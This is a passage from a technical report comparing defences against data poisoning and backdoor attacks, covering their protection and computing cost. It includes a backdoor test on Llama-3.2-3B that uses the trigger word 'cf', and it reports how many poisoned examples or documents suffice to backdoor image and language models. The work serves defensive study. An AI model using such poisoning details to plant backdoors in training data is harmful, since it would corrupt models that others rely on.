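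Backdoor tests support this. With differentially private training at ε = 1, Razmi and colleagues almost completely stopped a backdoor attack that used 500 poisoned examples, far more than the bound covers.

Defending against one or a few poisons also differs from defending against 500. In tests by Hong and colleagues, clipping alone worked well against a single poison but not against many. Enough poisons can also average out the noise, but this takes more poisons than overcoming clipping alone. On shopping records, successful attacks needed 27.5 poisons on average when the noise was strong enough to remove three quarters of a linear classifier's accuracy, compared with about one to five under clipping alone.

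#### A test on a language model

The clearest test of how protection depends on the number of poisons comes from Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*, a software library for studying how defences interact. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, to classify 67,349 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker inserted the meaningless word "cf" at a random place in some sentences and gave them all the same label. The researchers then measured how often the word produced that label in new sentences, over five runs for each setting.

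| Poisons | Share of the data | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01% | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| 67 | 0.1% | 99% | 4% | 2% |
| 673 | 1% | 100% | 55% | 50% |
| 3,367 | 5% | 100% | 97% | 99% |

Differentially private SGD is an excellent defence against 67 poisons. At ε = 8, it reduced the backdoor's success by 95 points and lowered accuracy by less than two points from a baseline of 95.8%. It had no effect against 3,367 poisons, so testing only one of these poison counts would have led to the wrong conclusion about the defence.

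Waheed and colleagues explain that clipping and noise suppress 67 poisons because they are a small set of outliers, whereas 3,367 poisons form a group large enough to share a gradient direction. Clipping limits each poison's gradient but does not stop the gradients in such a group from adding up. The signal-and-noise calculation shows the same effect.

The results match the bound proved by Ma and colleagues only in general shape, although Waheed and colleagues say that the pattern follows it. Protection fades as the number of poisons grows, but the numbers differ from the bound. At ε = 8, the bound would allow a single poison to succeed almost every time. It also implies that an attacker needs eight times as many poisons at ε = 1 as at ε = 8, yet the two settings gave nearly the same protection at every number of poisons. Most of the protection seems to come from something other than ε, perhaps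 the clipping. Waheed and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that attributes protection to clipping alone, and another that found private models could be easier to poison than ordinary ones.

The row with 673 poisons is the closest comparison to gradient matching, which also poisons 1% of the data. In that row, DP-SGD prevented about half of the backdoor's effect. Gradient matching might be easier to suppress, because the backdoor's poisons all share a trigger word and a label, so their gradients are probably much more similar than those of 500 slightly altered photographs. But Waheed and colleagues started from a pretrained model, which is easier to train privately than a randomly initialised one, and their attacker did not prepare for the defence.

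#### Progress since the first tests

Private training has improved much since 2020, when Geiping, Borgnia and their colleagues ran their tests. Their batch-clipped network reached 81.6% accuracy at the higher noise level, but with no real privacy guarantee. Google DeepMind's networks, trained from scratch with standard DP-SGD, have since reached 81.4% at ε = 8. According to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026), Google and Meta both use DP-SGD in their machine-learning services, and Google has trained a language model, VaultGemma, entirely with differential privacy.

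Better accuracy does not extend the guarantee to more poisons, and it could help the attacker. If DP-SGD has mostly stopped gradient matching by preventing networks from learning fine detail, a private network that learns more detail may also be easier to poison. Larger batches, one of the techniques behind the higher accuracy, increase the poisons' combined gradient relative to the noise, as they do for clean images, unless the defender also raises the noise multiplier.

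Determining how well differential privacy protects against gradient matching would require an experiment that clips each example's gradient, reports its ε, and lets the attacker prepare for the defence. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have run one.

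## What each defence costs to run

We can measure each defence's running time in ordinary training runs, meaning runs with no defence. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured 15 minutes for 40 passes over the data and 1 hour 18 minutes for 200, on a single A40 graphics card. CutMix takes almost exactly as long as one ordinary run, and filters should take about as long as two. Training against the defender's own poisons has taken as long as 22 runs. The running time of DP-SGD varies a lot with the software.

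### Filters train twice

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and deep k-NN all need features from a trained network. A defender who doesn't have one trains it on the whole dataset, scores the images, removes the suspicious ones and trains a new network on the rest. This takes about two training runs, plus the scoring.

The table shows measured times as multiples of the undefended time in the same test. Geiping and colleagues used an older graphics card.

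| Filter | Yang and colleagues, 40 passes | Yang and colleagues, 200 passes | Geiping and colleagues, patch backdoor | Geiping and colleagues, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Spectral signatures | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Deep k-NN | 9.7 | not tested | 9.9 | 26 |

A filter that discards many images makes the second run shorter. In the patch-backdoor test, spectral signatures probably removed three quarters of the data, so the second run would have taken a quarter as long as the first. Activation clustering took 1.7 runs in total, which suggests that it discarded at least 30% of the images. This supports the suspicion that much of the filter's apparent success comes from deleting large amounts of clean data.

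Activation clustering takes more compute if the defender uses the reclassification test, which trains another network without the suspicious clusters. Chen and colleagues note that this retraining can be computationally demanding and describe comparing cluster sizes as simpler and faster. Testing all the suspicious clusters together adds one training run, for a total of about three, while testing them one at a time would add a run for each cluster.

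Relabelling the poisoned examples can avoid most of the computation in the final training run. In Chen and colleagues' MNIST test, 14 passes over the relabelled images replaced an 80-pass run over the full dataset. The 14 passes processed about as many images as five full passes, or 6% of the run they replaced. Relabelling doesn't work on clean-label poisons, because their labels are already correct.

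Borgnia and colleagues point out that the defender can skip the first training run by using a ready-made feature extractor. Activation clustering and spectral signatures therefore need only about one run when the victim retrains just the last layer. Defenders can rarely skip the first run against backdoors, because the filter then needs a network that has trained on the poisoned data.

### The neighbour search should be cheap

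Deep k-NN's times look prohibitive, but the method itself does not require them. To find every image's nearest neighbours, the simplest approach compares all pairs of images. With 50,000 images and 512 features each, this takes

$$50{,}000^2\times 512\ \approx\ 1.3\times10^{12}$$

multiplications. Adding up the layers of the CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18 gives about 560 million multiplications for one forward pass, in which the network classifies one image. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, costs about twice as much. Training for 40 passes over the data therefore takes

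$$3\times 560\text{ million}\times 50{,}000\times 40\ \approx\ 3.4\times10^{15}$$

multiplications, about 2,600 times as many as the search. Computing the features takes one forward pass per image, which is 1/120 of the training run. If the search ran as efficiently as the training, it would take less than a second.

Subtracting two training runs from the 40-pass time that Yang and colleagues reported for deep k-NN leaves about 1 hour 55 minutes for the search. Liu and colleagues trained for 80 passes on the same kind of graphics card, and deep k-NN took 2 hours 55 minutes. Subtracting two training runs from that leaves almost the same search time. The search therefore seems to take about as long regardless of the number of training passes, and it is probably slow because of inefficient code, such as code that processes images one at a time.

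The search does become expensive on very large datasets, because its cost grows with the square of the number of images while the cost of training grows only in proportion. With N images, d features, E passes and A multiplications per forward pass, the search costs this fraction of a training run:

$$\frac{N^2d}{3AEN}=\frac{Nd}{3AE}.$$

A ResNet-18 needs about 1.8 billion multiply-adds to process one ImageNet image. If it trains for 40 passes over ImageNet, the deep k-NN search takes 0.3% as much computation as the training. The two would take equal computation at about 420 million images, roughly the size of LAION-400M. With two billion images, the search would take almost five times as much as the training. A defender with that much data would have to use an approximate search that does not compare every pair.

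Spectral signatures and activation clustering scale better than deep k-NN because the compute they need for scoring grows only in proportion to the number of images. All three filters must store the images' features, which take up about 0.1 GB for CIFAR-10 and 4 TB for two billion images.

### Augmentation adds little, except for MaxUp

Mixup multiplies each of an image's 3,072 pixel values by a weight and adds the weighted images together. This is negligible next to the 1.7 billion multiplications needed to train on the image once. CutMix only copies pixels. In the patch-backdoor test by Geiping and colleagues, training took 16 minutes 45 seconds with CutMix and 16 minutes 47 seconds without it. Training with patches of random noise pasted into the images took about 20 minutes.

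MaxUp takes more compute because the network has to process every candidate image to find the one with the highest loss. If a forward pass takes one unit of compute and a backward pass takes two, an ordinary step takes three. With four candidates, MaxUp needs four forward passes and one backward pass, or six units, twice as many as an ordinary step. Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning*, measured 81 milliseconds for the forward pass of an image classifier and 164 for the backward pass, so the two-to-one ratio is realistic. Updating the parameters took another 38 milliseconds. With those times, a MaxUp step would take about 1.9 times as long as an ordinary one.

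Borgnia and colleagues call augmentation more efficient than filter defences because it avoids their additional training "in some settings". This saves about one training run when the defender trains from scratch, but almost nothing when a filter can use a ready-made feature extractor. The saving would also disappear if four-way mixup needed twice as many passes over the data to reach good accuracy.

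Friendly Noise also adds fairly little training time. It took 37 minutes for 80 passes, compared with an estimated 31 minutes for ordinary training at the speed Yang and colleagues measured. Making the noise with a smaller network would reduce the added time.

### Why DP-SGD needs more time and memory

Ordinary training computes one combined gradient for a whole batch, but DP-SGD needs the length of each example's gradient to clip it. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so one gradient takes up 44 MB, and separate gradients for a batch of 128 take up 5.6 GB. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) reports that DP-SGD's memory use peaked at about 40 GB when training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

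Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues measured how DP-SGD affects memory use and training speed. With an 87-million-parameter image classifier, a 40 GB card could fit 268 images at once in ordinary training, but only 35 with the DP-SGD library Opacus. In their timing breakdown, the backward pass went from 164 to 681 milliseconds because the card could no longer compute the whole batch's gradient in one calculation. Overall, training took 2.6 to 3.2 times as long for vision transformers and 4 to 8 times as long for ResNets. The slowdown was greater for wide networks than for deep ones.

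#### Clipping without storing the gradients

Ghost clipping avoids most of this memory use by computing the norm of a gradient without storing the gradient itself. If a layer receives the activations a and the loss has gradient g with respect to the layer's output, the gradient for the layer's weights contains the product of every entry of a with every entry of g. Its norm is therefore the norm of a times the norm of g.

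For example, if a = (3, 4) and g = (1, 2, 2), their lengths are 5 and 3. The weight gradient has six entries, 3, 6, 6, 4, 8 and 8, and its length is 15. The defender can get this length by multiplying 5 by 3, without computing the six entries. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the defender needs only 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

Ghost clipping computes the length of each example's gradient in one backward pass, scales down the loss of each example whose gradient is too long, and runs a second backward pass on the scaled losses. This gives the same result as clipping each gradient separately. In tests by Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues, ghost clipping let the graphics card fit 257 images at once, and efficient methods of this kind roughly halved the running time of DP-SGD. A version written in JAX, which compiles the calculation in advance, took only about 1.2 times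 as long as ordinary training.

Ghost clipping is harder to run on text because each example contains many words, and the memory it needs grows with the square of the text's length (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*). Their alternative estimates each gradient's norm from random projections and adjusts the noise to account for errors in the estimate. On a language model with one billion parameters, it used up to 40% less memory and half as much computation for the largest linear layer.

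#### Large batches

DP-SGD also works best with large batches, which take more computation for the same number of steps. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues used batches of about 25,000 images, which the software has to process in small pieces before adding up the gradients. A thousand steps of that size process 25 million images, equal to 500 passes over CIFAR-10 or 12.5 of the 40-pass runs, before counting any slowdown from clipping. The 2022 accuracy record also used many altered copies of each image, and the network has to process every copy.

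Replacing batch normalisation takes little computing, but it rules out using many existing networks as they are.

### Recent measurements of DP-SGD

In measurements from 2025 and 2026, differentially private training mostly took between one and three times as long as ordinary training. *DP-aware AdaLN-Zero* (2026) reports that private training of a diffusion model took 1.68 times as long per step on average, although the median step took more than twice as long.

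Fine-tuning a language model to assign diagnosis codes took 3.1 hours without differential privacy and between 4.9 and 9.6 hours with it, according to *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025). By contrast, *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found no statistically significant increase in time or energy for language models that write code. Both rose on average, though, and the reported statistics imply that the test covered only six models, so it could easily have missed a real increase.

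*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) gives a much higher figure of 10 to 30 times the ordinary time for a pass with DP-SGD, but takes it from earlier work. Better software has since made such slowdowns avoidable for many networks.

The poisoning papers report that DP-SGD adds little training time. Yang and colleagues list 16 minutes, compared with 15 for ordinary training, and Geiping and colleagues measured an increase of about 6%. These figures don't measure the running time of standard DP-SGD, which computes and clips a separate gradient for each example. Geiping and colleagues clipped the gradient of the whole batch instead, and Yang and colleagues probably did the same.

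### Attacking the network during training

Ordinary adversarial training with five attack steps needs a forward and a backward pass for each step, then one more of each to train on the result, so it should take six times as much computation as undefended training. Geiping and colleagues measured a factor of 5.2 when training only the last layer. Liu and colleagues report 2 hours 37 minutes for 80 epochs, about five times the estimated undefended time.

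Training against the defender's own gradient-matching poisons takes longer because each attack step must compute how changing an image would change a gradient. Yang and colleagues measured times equal to 7.5 to 9.7 ordinary training runs, depending on how much of each batch the defender poisoned. In the main test by Geiping and colleagues, the time rose from 16 minutes to 4 hours 14 minutes, or 16 runs. Their quickest tests, against the bullseye polytope attack, took just under four runs. Their slowest variant, which searched for the worst possible trigger patch during training, took more than six hours, or about 22 runs, and hardly reduced the success of the backdoors.

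An attacker who prepares for such a defence has to spend computing time on it too. Geiping and colleagues spent about four hours training the attacker's network with the defence, five minutes making the poisons and another four hours training the victim. At about eight hours per trial, 20 trials take 160 hours of computing, which helps explain why tests of these defences are so small.

The gradient-space filter EPIC takes far less time because it removes images during a single training run. Yang and colleagues measured 17 to 22 minutes for 40 passes, equivalent to 1.1 to 1.5 training runs. The strictest setting was the fastest because it discarded the most images, which shortened the later passes. On Tiny ImageNet, EPIC took one hour, the same as ordinary training, while training against the defender's own poisons took seven hours.

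### Filtering a language model's training data

Filtering takes more compute relative to training for a language model, because developers usually train it on each text only about once. Computing features takes one forward pass over all the text, which is a third of the training compute, compared with less than 1% for an image classifier trained for 40 passes. By the same arithmetic, training, scoring the data and training again would take an estimated 2.3 times the compute of one training run.

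A smaller model might do the scoring with much less compute. Training a 600-million-parameter model on the same text as a 13-billion-parameter model, then scoring that text with it, would take about 6% of the compute used to train the larger model. Souly and colleagues found that the same 250 documents could poison models of both sizes, so the small model might well learn the backdoor. It would still have to represent the poisons differently enough from clean text for a filter to find them.

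DP-SGD may take less compute than filtering at this scale. *FlashDP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the gradient calculations into fewer operations on the graphics card and clips each layer separately. With this method, the 13-billion-parameter Llama model processed text at 90% of the ordinary training speed on four cards, so training on the same text would take about 1.1 times as long. Smaller models slowed down more. One version of GPT-2 trained at 64% of the ordinary speed with FlashDP and 32% with Opacus.

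Differentially private SGD slows training, and the noise it adds also makes each word of training text less useful. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) found that private training needs a very different balance of model size, batch size and number of steps. Developers who copied the best settings for ordinary training would waste much of their computing budget.

### Tuning and the overall comparison

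A defender can tune a defence for clean accuracy but not for the attack's success rate, because they do not know the attacker's target. Geiping and colleagues say that filters need extensive tuning. A defender using spectral signatures could reuse the scores for each new guess at the number of poisons, but would need another final training run each time to measure the effect on accuracy.

Changing DP-SGD's noise, clipping norm, batch size or learning rate means repeating the private training. To plan the language model VaultGemma, its developers tested seven learning rates for every combination of model size and noise level they tried (*VaultGemma*, 2025). If a private run uses as much compute as three ordinary runs, testing seven learning rates uses as much compute as 21 ordinary runs.

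The table shows what one run of each defence requires, excluding tuning. Memory figures are estimates for CIFAR-10 unless otherwise noted. The figures for discarded data come from the accuracy and detection tests on the same dataset.

| Defence | Training runs | Extra memory | Main settings to tune | Clean data discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | About 2 (measured 1.4–2.7) | 0.1 GB | Assumed number of poisons | 7–15% for 250–500 assumed poisons |
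| Activation clustering | About 2, or 3 with reclassification | 0.1 GB | Test for poisoned clusters | Little if the test works, 30–47% if it deletes the smaller cluster of every class |
| Deep k-NN | About 2 with fast code (measured 6–10) | 0.1 GB | Number of neighbours | Less than 1% |
| EPIC | 1.1–1.5 | 0.1 GB | Number of medoids, when to start | About 40% in one retest |
| Mixup, CutMix | 1 | Almost none | Number of images mixed | None |
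| MaxUp, four candidates | About 2 | Little | Number and type of candidates | None |
| Friendly Noise | About 1.2 | 0.6 GB | Size and type of noise | None |
| Adversarial training | 5–6 | Little | Pixel bound, attack steps | None |
| Training against own poisons | About 4–22 | Not reported | Share of each batch poisoned, pixel bound | None |
| DP-SGD | 1.1–8 for the same number of passes | Little with ghost clipping, otherwise 5.6 GB for a batch of 128 | Noise, clipping norm, batch size, learning rate | None |
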